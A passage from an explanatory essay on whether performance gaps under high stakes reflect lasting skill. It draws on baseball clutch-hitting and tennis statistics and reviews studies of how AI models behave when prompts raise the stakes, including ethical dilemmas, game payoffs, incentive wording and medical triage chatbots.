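These counts are strong evidence against a large, stable skill, which would keep most players on one side of the average, but weaker evidence against a small one. A batter with ten full seasons and no true gap has a 15% chance of reaching both extremes by luck. If the 8,963 seasons had all belonged to batters with ten seasons each, luck alone would have put about 135 of those batters on the list, and a small skill would barely change that number.

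### Comparing the spread with luck

An analyst can also test for a lasting difference without comparing seasons, by checking whether the measured gaps are more spread out than luck alone would make them. In *Does Clutch Hitting Exist?*, Tom Tango applied this test to 340 hitters from 1999 to 2002. Luck alone should have put 232 of them within one standard deviation of expectation, but only 214 were. The overall spread was 1.12 times what he expected from luck, which implies that about 20% of the variance (1 − 1/1.12²) came from true gaps.

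As James pointed out, both halves of a gap contain luck, but Tango calculated the expected luck from the clutch appearances alone and left out the baseline. His hitters averaged 325 clutch appearances over the four years. If those were about a sixth of all their appearances, luck in the baseline would explain roughly two-thirds of the excess variance. Some evidence of a skill would remain, but the skill would be much smaller than Tango estimated.

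Andrew Dolphin found a small clutch-hitting skill in a study of on-base percentage, the share of plate appearances in which a batter reaches base, as quoted in Dan Agonistes' *Clutch Hitting* (2004). An average hitter with 150 clutch appearances in a season reaches base 49 times, and luck typically moves that number by 5.7. A hitter whose clutch ability is one standard deviation above average reaches base only 1.1 more times. In *Clutch Hitting* (2004), an online discussion of the study, Dolphin said that only 0.4% of simulations without any clutch skill were as far from expectation as the real data. He calculated that a skill of this size would produce a correlation of just .04 between seasons.

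That is about what Cramer and Palmer later found and dismissed. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether a number that small should be called a skill. The choice of statistic may also matter. Birnbaum noted on his blog, Sabermetric Research (2008), that the studies with null results had mostly used batting average or OPS. Walks don't count towards batting average and matter less in OPS than in on-base percentage, so he wondered whether the effect was limited to walks.

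### Why nobody can name the clutch hitters

Tango and Dolphin published their fullest results in *The Book* (2006), written with Mitchel Lichtman. *Clutch skill DOES exist* (2009), a post on the book's website, quotes the main findings. About one batter in six raises his on-base percentage by at least eight points under high pressure, and about as many lower theirs by at least that much. On a measure that gives more credit for more valuable hits, about a third of batters gain or lose at least six points.

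Yet a batter would need about 7,600 clutch plate appearances before his own record deserved as much weight as the group average:

weight = clutch appearances / (clutch appearances + 7,600)

For 100 clutch appearances, the weight is 100/7,700, or 1.3%. If a batter did 50 points better than usual in those appearances, the best forecast is that he will do about 0.65 points better in future ones. At 150 clutch appearances a season, he would need about 50 seasons to reach 7,600.

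If true gaps and luck both follow bell curves and the average gap is zero, the formula also gives the probability that a batter's measured gap has the same sign as his true gap. That probability is 54% after one season of 150 clutch appearances and 63% after ten such seasons. Even after 7,600 appearances, it is only 75%.

Clutch ability can therefore vary across a group even if nobody can say who has it. An analyst with data on thousands of batters can detect this variation because most of the luck averages out across them, but it doesn't average out within one batter's short record. Tango conceded in *Clutch Hitting Exists* (2003) that by the time a player had enough appearances for a confident judgment, his career would be nearly over.

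Penn Today's *Running with the stats* (2005) describes a study in which a researcher named Fuld classed 1% to 4% of major-league players as clutch hitters. That percentage alone is not evidence of a skill, because an analyst who tested every batter separately at the usual 5% level would label 2.5% of them clutch hitters by luck.

Reputation might contain information that the statistics miss, so Tango asked fans of all 30 teams whom they would want at bat in a crucial moment. On average, the players they chose were 20 points worse than the best available hitter on the fuller measure. In the clutch appearances that followed, the fans' choices still did worse, but by only 10 points. The fans may have known something, but even with nearly 2,000 clutch appearances, this narrowing of the gap could easily have come from luck.

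The same thing can happen with AI agents. If their true gaps have a spread of 3 percentage points around zero, a gap measured on 40 serious requests has a reliability of only 0.22. A tester who measured 100 such agents twice, with new requests the second time, would have about a 60% chance of detecting that their gaps differ. But any one agent's measured gap would have the right sign only about two times in three.

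A less noisy measure may make lasting differences easier to detect. Carleton measured how much batters' rate of swinging at the first pitch changes when leverage doubles. From 2009 to 2013, this change had a season-to-season correlation of .30, about four times that of the usual clutch statistic. Batters who swing more under pressure also seem to get slightly different results. In one example at double the average leverage, such a batter strikes out 17.7% of the time, compared with 18.3% for a batter whose swing rate doesn't change. Carleton had not yet checked whether the extra swings produced more runs. So some batters do respond to pressure in a lasting way, but this doesn't establish that the response makes them better or worse.

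### Persistent differences in tennis

The best-known tennis study, by González-Díaz and colleagues, reached a more positive conclusion. They used point-by-point data from twelve years of the US Open to estimate each player's critical ability, meaning how well he adapts his play to the importance of the point, and reported persistent differences between players. According to an account from the Kellogg School of Management, where one of the researchers worked, a player with more critical ability than his opponent was more likely to win the important points.

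The estimated effects were large. Critical ability was about as closely related to a player's professional rating as his ability to return serve. Improving critical ability would raise an average professional's rating 41% as much as improving his serve, arguably the most important skill in the sport.

The link with ratings is useful evidence because it means the estimates can be compared with something other than another noisy gap, but the ratings aren't entirely independent of the estimates. A player who happens to win important points at the US Open also tends to win matches there, which raises his rating. This overlap would make the link look stronger than it is, but it is probably limited, since the US Open is only one tournament in a long season. A significant difference across players also doesn't mean that each player's critical ability is known precisely.

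The contrast with baseball may be smaller than research on the two sports suggests. In Dolphin's figures, a good clutch hitter gains 1.1 successes in 150 clutch appearances, while a good overall hitter gains 3.9. Clutch ability therefore varies about 28% as much as ordinary ability to reach base. The 41% for tennis is an effect on career ratings, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but neither is negligible. Clutch hitters are so hard to identify because luck strongly affects results over 150 plate appearances.

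More recent work supports the tennis result only indirectly. A player normally wins a tennis game by winning at least four points and leading by at least two. Two players who win the same share of points can therefore win different numbers of games, depending on when their points come. *Rules create unequal rewards* (2026) gives an example from women's tennis. The study calculates a theoretical limit on how often a player can win games with a given average number of points per game, and finds that elite players come closer to it. This suggests that they adapt well to the scoring system. The study does not replicate the 2012 one, which estimated how each player responds to the importance of a point.

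Lasting differences might be larger or easier to find in tennis, partly because players can choose when to make an effort. On the T (2016), a tennis statistics blog, calculates how much each point affects the server's chance of winning the game. The effect is only 4% when the server leads by three points to none, but 70% when the receiver is one point from winning the game at 30–40. A player who saves energy on the first kind of point will have more for the second, and some players may be better at this than others. A batter comes up only four or five times in a typical game and has little reason to hold back. Cramer and Palmer ask why anyone would admire a clutch hitter if his record means he tries less hard the rest of the time.

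Tennis also provides more data per player, since a long match can contain over 200 points, more than a batter's clutch appearances in a whole season. A tennis player also faces the same opponent on important and unimportant points, whereas a batter in a close game often faces a fresh relief pitcher chosen for the situation. But men win about 64% of points when serving and only 37% when receiving, so an analyst has to separate the two roles, as Martín and colleagues did.

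## Is the gap caused by the stakes or by something else about the cases?

A batter who always faces the other team's best pitcher in close games will hit worse in those games every season, even if he feels no pressure. Testing whether the gap persists across seasons can't rule this out, because the harder pitching recurs just as a weakness under pressure would.

The firm's agent, which handled 95% of routine requests correctly but only 85% of serious ones, may have a similar problem. Serious requests may take more steps. If the agent gets each step right 99.5% of the time, whatever the stakes, it will complete about 95% of ten-step requests and 85% of 32-step requests, so length alone could produce the whole gap. Serious requests may also involve products or legal terms that were rare in the model's training data, and a reviewer who knows that a lot of money is at stake may grade the answers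 more strictly. Statisticians call such a difference a confounder, which is something that accompanies high stakes and separately affects performance.

### How important at-bats differ from the rest

Retrosheet's *In Search Of Clutch Hitting* compares at-bats with and without a runner in scoring position (on second or third base) from 1960 to 2004. This is a rough measure of stakes, since it includes at-bats by teams that were winning easily. Under the official rules, batters hit .260 with runners in scoring position and .258 otherwise. But those rules leave sacrifice flies, which are caught balls that allow a runner to score, out of the average, even though most are failed attempts at a hit. When Retrosheet counted them as outs, the average with runners in scoring position fell to .251, and the gap went from about +1 point to −7.

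Retrosheet then checked what else differed when runners were in scoring position, using the batting average plus slugging percentage (bases gained from hits per at-bat) of 727 batters with long careers. The average batter did 27 points worse in those situations. He more often faced pitchers who threw with the arm he hit worse against, which explains 1 to 5 points, depending on which side he batted from. But the pitchers were 3 to 4 points easier to hit, because the one who had let the runners reach base was usually still pitching. These differences roughly cancel and leave most of the gap unexplained.

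Some of the remaining gap comes from the choice of baseline. Batters do unusually well with a runner on first base only, partly because a fielder has to stay near the runner and leaves a hole in the defence. Across all batters, the combined measure was .631 with runners in scoring position, .686 with a runner on first only and .642 with the bases empty. The gap is −21 points if the baseline includes both of the other situations, but only −11 if it includes just the bases-empty cases. About half of the apparent decline therefore comes from batters' advantage in one kind of routine case.

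When high-stakes cases are those late in close games, batters face better pitchers than usual, because managers bring in their best. *Clutch Hitting Revisited* points out that two other changes raise batting figures then. Managers use more pinch-hitters (substitute batters), and pitchers give twice as many intentional walks (deliberately letting a batter go to first base). Cramer and Palmer estimate that these changes roughly offset the better pitching, and conclude that tension has little or no effect on the average batter. That conclusion depends on their estimates being accurate. If they overestimated the effect of the pitching by 10 points, a real decline of 10 points under pressure would look like no decline.

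The pitching is slightly easier than usual under one definition of high stakes and harder under another, so an analyst can't assume that high-stakes cases are more difficult.

### Opponents who trouble some batters more than others

Adjusting every batter's results by the same amount doesn't fully correct for better pitching if it hurts some batters more than others. Dolphin found a small clutch skill in on-base percentage, but also found that power hitters tended to do worse in clutch situations, while contact hitters, who concentrate on putting the ball in play, tended to do better. Power hitters may cope badly with pressure, or managers may save for close games the relief pitchers who are best at getting power hitters out.

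Dolphin pointed out that the pattern was weaker in the highest-pressure situations, where one might expect those relief pitchers most often. This is some evidence against the second explanation, but he conceded that it was unclear how to settle the question without knowing what pitches each batter had faced. Cramer and Palmer noticed a similar tendency in their own list of career clutch scores and suspected that slight weaknesses in their measures might be the cause.

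Baseball Prospectus suggests that some batters may struggle in the playoffs because they built up their statistics against bad pitching. Suppose one batter hits .320 against weak pitchers and .220 against strong ones, while another hits .280 and .260. If they face both kinds equally often during the regular season, both will hit .270. If they face only strong pitchers in the playoffs, the first will fall by 50 points and the second by 10. This difference would recur every year, and a manager would be right to prefer the second batter in the playoffs, even though neither batter has reacted to the stakes.

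### Shared and individual effects

In 1994, the statistician Jim Albert tried to separate the effects that situations have on all batters from those peculiar to individuals. He used records from the 1992 season, and Sidhu (2011), in *Instant Replay*, describes the analysis, which covered 154 players. For each situation, such as playing at home, Albert assumed that

log-odds of a hit = player's ability + situation's effect on that player

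and that the effects on different players came from a common curve. The centre of the curve is the shared effect, and its width shows how much players differ. Albert chose a curve with thicker tails than the usual bell curve, which allows for a few exceptional players.

The largest shared effect came from the count, the number of balls and strikes so far in the at-bat. Players hit 123 points lower when behind in the count than when ahead. They hit 20 points higher against pitchers who threw with the opposite arm, 11 points higher against pitchers who relied on ground balls and 8 points higher at home. The curves had roughly the same width in every situation, so the situations differed mainly in their shared effects. Nine players had extreme individual effects, but many of them had shown the opposite tendency over the previous four years. The similar widths are weaker evidence than they seem,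 because Albert began each analysis with the same assumption about the width, taken from earlier home and away records.

Even a shared effect of 123 points needn't mean that batters perform worse. A batter can strike out only if he already has two strikes. Suppose he gets a hit 33% of the time when he puts the ball in play, whatever the count. In at-bats that end before he has two strikes, he hits .330. If he strikes out in 35% of the at-bats that reach two strikes, he hits only .215 in those, which is 115 points lower even though he hits the ball just as well. Albert (2004), in *A Batting Average*, notes that many people misinterpret the drop. Stotz and Bickel (2002), in *Batting Average by Count and Pitch Type*, quote a sportswriter who saw that good hitters had high averages on the first pitch and concluded that batters should swing at it more often.

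A smaller disadvantage remains even without strikeouts. *Bayesian Workflow of a Situational Random Effects Model* (Albert, 2024) examined only balls put into play in the first half of the 2023 season. Batters hit the ball less effectively when behind in the count than when the count was neutral. The disadvantage seemed to vary widely between batters, but it varied about as much in simulated seasons in which every batter had the same true disadvantage. Albert believes that most situations in baseball have a real effect that is the same for everyone.

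Batting with runners in scoring position may be an exception. *Curve Ball* (Mead, 2002), a review of a book by Albert and Jay Bennett, reports their findings from the 1998 season. Luck could explain the differences between grass and artificial turf, and luck plus a shared advantage of 12 points could explain those between home and away games. Neither could explain how much batters' gaps varied when they had runners in scoring position. Retrosheet found less evidence of individual differences in its 727 careers, because in 116 of 1,000 random simulations the gaps varied more than the real ones did. Even if some batters are better with runners on base, the reason could be the pitching or the position of the fielders rather than the stakes.

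### Adjusting for difficulty

One remedy is to compare serious cases with routine cases of similar difficulty. Suppose the firm grades every request as easy or hard.

| Difficulty | Routine requests | Routine success rate | Serious requests | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,800 | 97% | 20 | 19.4 |
| Hard | 200 | 77% | 20 | 15.4 |
| Total | 2,000 | 95% | 40 | 34.8 |

At its routine rates, the agent would succeed in 34.8 of the 40 serious requests, or 87%. It succeeded in 34, or 85%, so the adjusted gap is −2 points instead of −10. The standard error is still about 5 points, because the adjustment doesn't add any serious cases.

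The method assumes that hard serious requests are no harder than hard routine ones, apart from the stakes. If the agent would succeed on only 70% of the hard serious requests even with little at stake, the expected number of successes is 33.4 and the adjusted gap becomes +1.5 points. An error in this assumption matters most when difficulty has a much larger effect than the thing being studied. For example, *A Bayesian analysis of the time through the order penalty in baseball* (2022) found that the quality of the batter and pitcher affected the outcome of a plate appearance far more than playing at home or how many batters the pitcher had already faced.

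The firm also has to measure difficulty without using the results it wants to explain. If it called a request hard because its agent had failed on it, adjusting for difficulty could make any gap disappear. *Personnel-adjustment for home run park effects in Major League Baseball* (Osborne, 2025) estimates how much each ballpark affects home runs, using players' results at other parks to measure their abilities. The firm could similarly grade the difficulty of its requests by how often other models fail on them.

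Some differences should not be adjusted for. If high stakes cause the agent to write long, confused replies, comparing only replies of equal length would remove part of the effect the firm is trying to measure.

### The double difference

Another remedy is to measure how other models' performance changes on the same cases:

double difference = this model's gap − average gap of comparable models on the same cases

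Suppose five comparable agents handle the firm's requests and have an average gap of −8 points. The firm's agent has a gap of −10, so its double difference is −2. Whatever makes the serious requests hard should lower the other agents' success rates too, so nobody has to grade the requests for difficulty.

The double difference, an agent's gap minus the average gap, works if the extra difficulty lowers every agent's success rate by the same amount, as in Albert's model of a shared effect. It can fail if one performer faces a particular disadvantage in the high-stakes cases. Al Martin, a left-handed batter in Retrosheet's study, did 155 points worse with runners in scoring position. The average batter did 27 points worse, so Martin's double difference was −128. But in those situations he faced many more left-handed pitchers, who are harder for left-handed batters to hit. Retrosheet expected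 this to lower his results by 17 points, compared with about 2 for the average batter, so about 15 points of his double difference came from the pitchers he faced. An AI agent that is weak at legal language would have the same problem if serious requests contained more of it. If the agents' routine success rates differ, the result also depends on whether the gaps are measured in percentages or log-odds.

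The double difference can't detect an effect of stakes that all the models share, and neither can the residuals from a fitted line. If high stakes alone lowered every comparable agent's score by 8 points and the firm's agent's score by 10, the double difference would be only −2. A buyer can use it to choose between agents, but not to judge whether any of them is safe to use on serious requests.

### Matched pairs

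In a matched pair, a tester gives an AI model two versions of a scenario that differ only in how much is at stake. Suppose a model responds to 40 such pairs. It succeeds on both versions in 31 pairs and fails on both in three. In five pairs it succeeds only when the stakes are low, and in one pair only when they are high. It therefore succeeds on 36 of the 40 low-stakes versions and 32 of the 40 high-stakes versions, a gap of −10 percentage points.

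The difficulty of the scenarios can't explain this gap, because each scenario appears once on each side. Pairing also reduces the standard error to about 5.9 points, compared with 7.9 for two separate sets of 40 scenarios with the same success rates. But only six pairs had different results, and they split five to one. If the stakes made no difference, each of the six would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time.

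The main difficulty is changing only the stakes, because raising them often changes the right action too. An agent should probably pay a $20 refund at once but ask a human to approve one of $200,000. Suppose the tester counted only completed refunds as successes, but in three of the five pairs where the agent failed only at high stakes, it had sensibly asked for approval. Regrading those three as successes raises the high-stakes result to 35 out of 40 and reduces the gap to −2.5 points.

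The tester can write separate grading rules for the low-stakes and high-stakes versions of a task, but one rule may be stricter than the other. Using only tasks with the same right answer at any stakes, such as adding up an invoice, avoids this problem, but it excludes many of the decisions people worry about most, where part of the skill is knowing when to be more careful.

The wording used to describe the stakes can also lower performance, because a paragraph explaining that a mistake would bankrupt the customer makes the request longer and may distract the model. The tester can check this with a third version that contains an equally long but unimportant addition. If the model succeeds 36 times on the plain version, 34 times with the unimportant addition and 32 times with the threat of bankruptcy, the stakes can account for only two of the four lost successes.

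Even a perfect set of pairs measures only the effect of stakes on those scenarios. To predict how often the agent will fail on real serious requests, which may also be harder, the firm still needs the unadjusted gap.

Giving the same pairs to several models separates the effect of stakes that the models share from the effect specific to each model. If the models' success rates fall by an average of 6 points and one model's falls by 10, 6 points of its decline are shared and 4 are its own. A double difference calculated from ordinary records could measure only the 4 points, because the shared effect of stakes can't be separated there from the difficulty of the cases.

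## What happens to AI models' behaviour when the stakes are raised?

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi ran an experiment of this kind on 12 models, using dilemmas about honesty, confidentiality and autonomy (a person's right to make their own decisions) in medicine, law, finance and national security. Each dilemma has a low-stakes and a high-stakes version with the same right answer. For example, a doctor must tell a patient the truth about omitted information whether the consequences are serious or minor. To keep the right answer the same, the researchers never raised the stakes past a threshold in the professional codes, such as the level of danger at which a doctor may break confidentiality.

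The researchers built 144 scenarios from 18 base scenarios by varying the stakes, whether the model made the decision or only advised on it, and whether the text named the profession. Each model answered every scenario ten times, which gave 17,280 responses. Three AI judges compared each response with what the codes require and gave it 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial or hedged match and 0 for a mismatch. The response's final score was the median of the three.

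The models averaged 93.7% at high stakes and 83.4% at low stakes, a gap of 10.3 points. Changing the model's role or naming the profession moved the average by only about one point, so small differences in wording are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### How much evidence stands behind each gap

The gap between high-stakes and low-stakes scores varies widely around the average. Splitting the results by model, profession and value gives 144 cells, with a median gap close to zero. But 43 cells have a gap of more than 20 points, 38 of them positive and five negative. The largest is for Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 100% on medical honesty at high stakes and 8.8% at low stakes.

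The 18 base scenarios are spread across 12 cells for each model, an average of one and a half per cell. The percentages in the most extreme cells are consistent with about 40 responses at each level of stakes, which is the number a single base scenario would produce with four versions at each level and ten responses to each version. Forty responses at each level leave little doubt that Llama 3.1 70B treats this dilemma differently when the stakes are raised. But they provide only one case as evidence about medical honesty in general, and because this gap is the largest of 144, it would probably be smaller on a new dilemma.

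The pooled gap has more behind it, but still only 18 base scenarios. When Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi left out each one in turn, the gap ranged from +7.1 to +12.3 points. This shows that no single base scenario produces the whole effect. It doesn't show what would happen with 18 new ones. A method called the jackknife gives a rough answer by turning the shifts from leaving out each item into a standard error:

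standard error = √[(n − 1)/n × sum of squared shifts]

Here n is 18, and the two known extremes are shifts of −3.2 and +2.0 points. Even if none of the other 16 omissions changed the result, the standard error would be about 3.7 points, giving a 95% interval from about +3 to +18. If those 16 shifts roughly followed a bell curve between the extremes, the standard error would be about 6 points and the interval would run from about −2 to +22. Both calculations treat the base scenarios as equally weighted, which is only approximately right. A new set of similar dilemmas would probably show a positive average gap again, but it might be small.

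The pooled gap changes little with the choice of judge, ranging from 9.2 to 11.3 points when each judge is used alone, but one of the most striking results depends heavily on that choice. In dilemmas about protecting an institution's secrets, the panel gave the models 88.2% at high stakes and 9.9% at low stakes, a gap of 78 points. Under GPT-5.6 Luna alone, the scores were 75.0% and 75.6%, but the other two judges rejected nearly all the low-stakes responses and outvoted it. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi treat this gap only as an illustration. Without the national-security dilemmas, the pooled gap is still +7.6 points.

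### More disclosure when the harm looks worse

In medical confidentiality, ten of the 12 models did worse at high stakes. Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5% to 30.0%. If each model were equally likely to improve or worsen, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. But the models probably all read versions of the same base scenario. Their agreement shows that this dilemma affects most models alike, but another dilemma about medical confidentiality might not.

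Comparing different dilemmas gives better evidence. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that models become more willing to disclose information as the possible harm grows. Disclosure is the right answer in the medical honesty dilemmas and the wrong one in the confidentiality dilemmas, so this one tendency would raise honesty scores and lower confidentiality scores. The national-security dilemmas involving individuals also fit this explanation. Honesty scores rose from 56.2% at low stakes to 93.2% at high stakes, while confidentiality scores fell from 95.9% to 81.0%.

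This shared tendency is the most useful finding, although it still needs testing on new dilemmas. The positive pooled gap will probably recur only if the mixture of cases is similar. A test with more confidentiality dilemmas and fewer honesty dilemmas could produce a negative average even if the models behaved the same way. The results for single models in single cells are based on too little data to treat as lasting traits.

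### Multiplying the penalties in a game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five models play the game against copies of themselves. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received no penalty and the other received 10. The researchers multiplied every penalty by one of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000. Standard game theory predicts no change in behaviour, because the options still compare the same way.

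Each model played 200 games of ten rounds at each scale, for 10,000 games in total. The table shows the lowest and highest cooperation rates over the ten scales.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Range in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | 8.1 (6.2–13.5) |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | 9.5 (6.8–15.8) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | 19.0 (16.5–24.0) |
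| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | 24.3 (20.0–29.0) |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | 63.6 (58.8–68.6) |

The range, the highest value minus the lowest, is always positive, so the intervals can't show whether the effect is real. Han and colleagues therefore shuffled the scale labels among the games to see what ranges chance would produce. For every model, a range as large as the real one was very rare after shuffling. The models often moved in opposite directions, so cooperation averaged over all five varied by only 15.4 points, much less than Grok's did.

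It is less clear that the models were responding to stakes. The largest changes came when the penalties were small fractions, and raising them from ordinary numbers to thousands had no consistent effect. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told to be cooperative. The models may have had trouble with decimals, and the experiment can't separate the effect of a number's size from the effect of how it is written. It also used just one game, so its narrow intervals describe repeated play of that game and are little evidence about cooperation elsewhere.

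### Promised consequences and encouragement

People often try harder when they care about the result. To test whether models do too, Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as which lives to save or which policies to adopt. Each model's choices were consistent enough to rank the outcomes. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, in which a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the piece won. AI judges, which did not see these promises, compared 8,400 pairs of pieces. In each pair, one piece was written to win funding for an outcome the model had ranked highly, and the other for an outcome it had ranked low.

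The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7–53.6), excluding ties. This null result is more informative than most because the same procedure detected other effects. Pieces written with an added direct appeal to perform well won 76.8% of the time (71.8–81.8), and the appeal had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2% (57.1–65.7).

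Pieces written to fund a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time (35.7–45.3) against pieces with no sponsor. The researchers chose causes that the models' training had probably taught them to avoid, and they removed outright refusals before judging, so the drop may reflect reluctance to help with harm. It doesn't show that the models work better for outcomes they like, since pieces written for preferred outcomes did no better than pieces with no promised outcome.

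Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found a similar asymmetry in five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. They placed one of ten short messages, or no message, before a task. One message promised a $1,000 reward for success, and another said that the model's effort would make no real difference. Both discouraging messages lowered effort and performance in all five models, as rated by an AI judge. Messages meant to increase effort, including promises and threats, helped some models but not others. These messages still raised the models' own ratings of their motivation, so a model's report of higher motivation is weak evidence that it will do better work.

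These two experiments vary what a model could gain or bring about, rather than the harm a user would suffer from a wrong answer. They suggest that raising the stakes in a prompt changes the quality of the work mainly when the wording also implies how hard the model should try.

### Advice on major decisions

Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, asked five models 100 questions, 20 each about ending a relationship, leaving a job, having children, moving and investing. GPT-4o judged how safe the advice was. Scores ranged from 89.97% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 100% for o4-mini. This test had no matching questions about minor decisions, so it can't show whether the advice is more or less safe when the stakes are higher.

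The researchers give no intervals for the scores. If o4-mini gave no unsafe answers to 100 independent questions, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate of unsafe answers at about 3%. Claude's lower score is harder to interpret because the scoring penalised direct instructions. It lost marks partly for telling users to leave clearly abusive partners, which many people would consider good advice.

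Cahyono and Subramanian compared the internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 50 high-stakes and 50 low-stakes prompts. They then added the average difference to that activity while the model answered other questions, and they report that its answers became more cautious. But in their own example, the model answered a question about walking or stretching with advice about buying a laptop, so the intervention may have damaged the answer as well as altering its tone.

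### Medical triage

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Tests of chatbots on triage usually compare different patients, and the chatbot's task is to recognise how serious each case is. These tests can show whether a chatbot fails more often in emergencies, but not whether high stakes cause the failures.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's health product on 60 short written cases, each with 16 versions that varied the patient's race, sex and circumstances. The product missed 33 of 64 emergencies (51.6%), advising care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. For less urgent cases with one clear answer, it was right in 287 of 416 responses (69.0%). Its accuracy was therefore about 21 percentage points lower in emergencies.

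The 64 emergency responses came from only four vignettes, which described an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without test results. ChatGPT Health missed 28 of 32 asthma emergencies and five of 32 diabetic ones, so the headline figure averages failure rates of 88% and 16%. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it missed none of 128. Across all six conditions, it missed 33 of 192, or 17%. The choice of conditions probably changed the result far more than random variation between responses did.

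Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave the same vignettes to OpenEvidence, a product for doctors. It missed 12.5% of the emergencies, all in versions without test results. Calculated from the reported totals, its accuracy on the less urgent cases was 68.6%, almost the same as ChatGPT Health's, excluding its refusals to answer. Accuracy on emergencies was therefore 19 points higher than on less urgent cases for OpenEvidence, but 21 points lower for ChatGPT Health. This difference between the products comes almost entirely from two medical conditions.

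A missed emergency doesn't necessarily mean that a chatbot misread the case. As *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) argues, triage involves both an estimate of how likely an emergency is and a threshold for acting on it. The sensible threshold depends on the costs of the two kinds of error:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed emergency)

If missing an emergency is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary hospital visit, a chatbot should send anyone whose chance of an emergency is above 5% to hospital. A system might estimate that chance well and still miss many emergencies because its threshold is too high. ChatGPT Health wrongly sent only about 10% of non-emergency cases to hospital, which is consistent with a high threshold, but we can't tell from its default answers alone whether its threshold is too high.

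Psychiatric cases show the opposite pattern. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, used 112 vignettes, of which 28 were emergencies. The chatbots missed the emergency in 23 of 415 responses, or 5.5% (95% interval 1.8% to 15.9%, allowing for repeated use of the same vignettes). Their average accuracy on the three less urgent levels was 39.4%, about 55 points lower than on emergencies.

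This large positive gap mostly reflects caution. Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 recommended more urgent care than necessary. A chatbot that sent every patient to hospital would have a gap of +100. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots ranked cases by urgency similarly and differed mainly in their thresholds. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to give more false alarms. Several chatbots caught all 28 emergencies, but the interval for each goes down to 87.7%. The interval for chatbots that caught 26 runs from 76.5% to 99.1%, so a test of this size can't reliably show which of them is safer.

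*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports results for three models on respiratory questions. The table compares these results with those from the other tests and gives the number of distinct emergencies each result is based on.

| Test | Distinct emergencies | Correct in emergencies | Correct in other cases | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
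| ChatGPT Health | 4 vignettes, 2 conditions | 48.4% | 69.0% | −21 |
| OpenEvidence | the same 4 | 87.5% | 68.6% | +19 |
| 15 chatbots, psychiatry | 28 | 94.4% | 39.4% | +55 |
| ChatGPT-5.5, respiratory | up to 50 | 84% | 91% | −7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, respiratory | up to 50 | 72% | 87% | −15 |
| Grok 4.1, respiratory | up to 50 | 62% | 82% | −20 |

In the respiratory rows, high-risk cases count as emergencies, and answers close enough to the reference are accepted. If the cases are independent, each of the three gaps in these rows has a standard error of 6 to 8 points. The two larger gaps are then more than two standard errors below zero, but the differences between the models are less certain.

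Results from smaller tests also conflict. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, 25 of 50 vignettes were emergencies, and six models generally recognised the emergencies better than the routine cases. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* included five emergencies, and ChatGPT and Gemini recognised all of them. A perfect record on five independent cases is compatible with missing up to 45% of emergencies. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* found that one model under-triaged almost all urgent cases in Japanese. The audit's 1,422 urgent outputs include repeated runs, so they represent fewer distinct emergencies.

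The answer format also affects the result. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT Health's 60 vignettes to six other models. On the four emergency vignettes, the models missed 17% with the original instructions. With the cases rewritten as ordinary patient messages, they missed 50% when answering freely and 21% when choosing a letter. With the original wording but free answers, they missed 35%.

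Every free-text answer counted as a "miss" was labelled as advising care within 24 to 48 hours. Many of these answers advised same-day care, and a visit to the emergency department if a reading was high or symptoms returned. Part of the difference therefore comes from forcing conditional advice into one of four categories. A doctor who reviewed some of the answers also doubted that the asthma case should have been labelled an emergency. The study reports no uncertainty intervals that account for the small number of emergencies.

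### Gaps on fresh scenarios

These experiments all show that a model's behaviour can change when a prompt describes larger consequences or a more serious case, but the direction of the change varies. Performance rises when the change favours the answer the test counts as correct, and falls when it doesn't, as with disclosure in ContextAdapt and caution in psychiatric triage. The average over several models doesn't reliably show how any one of them behaves.

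None of the studies has shown that a particular model's stakes gap persists on new base scenarios. Nahum and colleagues report a correlation of .88 between repeated ratings of motivation, but the models rated the same tasks both times. When Weilnhammer and colleagues had a different model rewrite the patients' messages, the chatbots' accuracies correlated at .957 with the original ones. The underlying cases were the same, so this shows stability across wording. The appeal for effort in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment worked across several kinds of task, but that effect is common to the models rather than specific to one.

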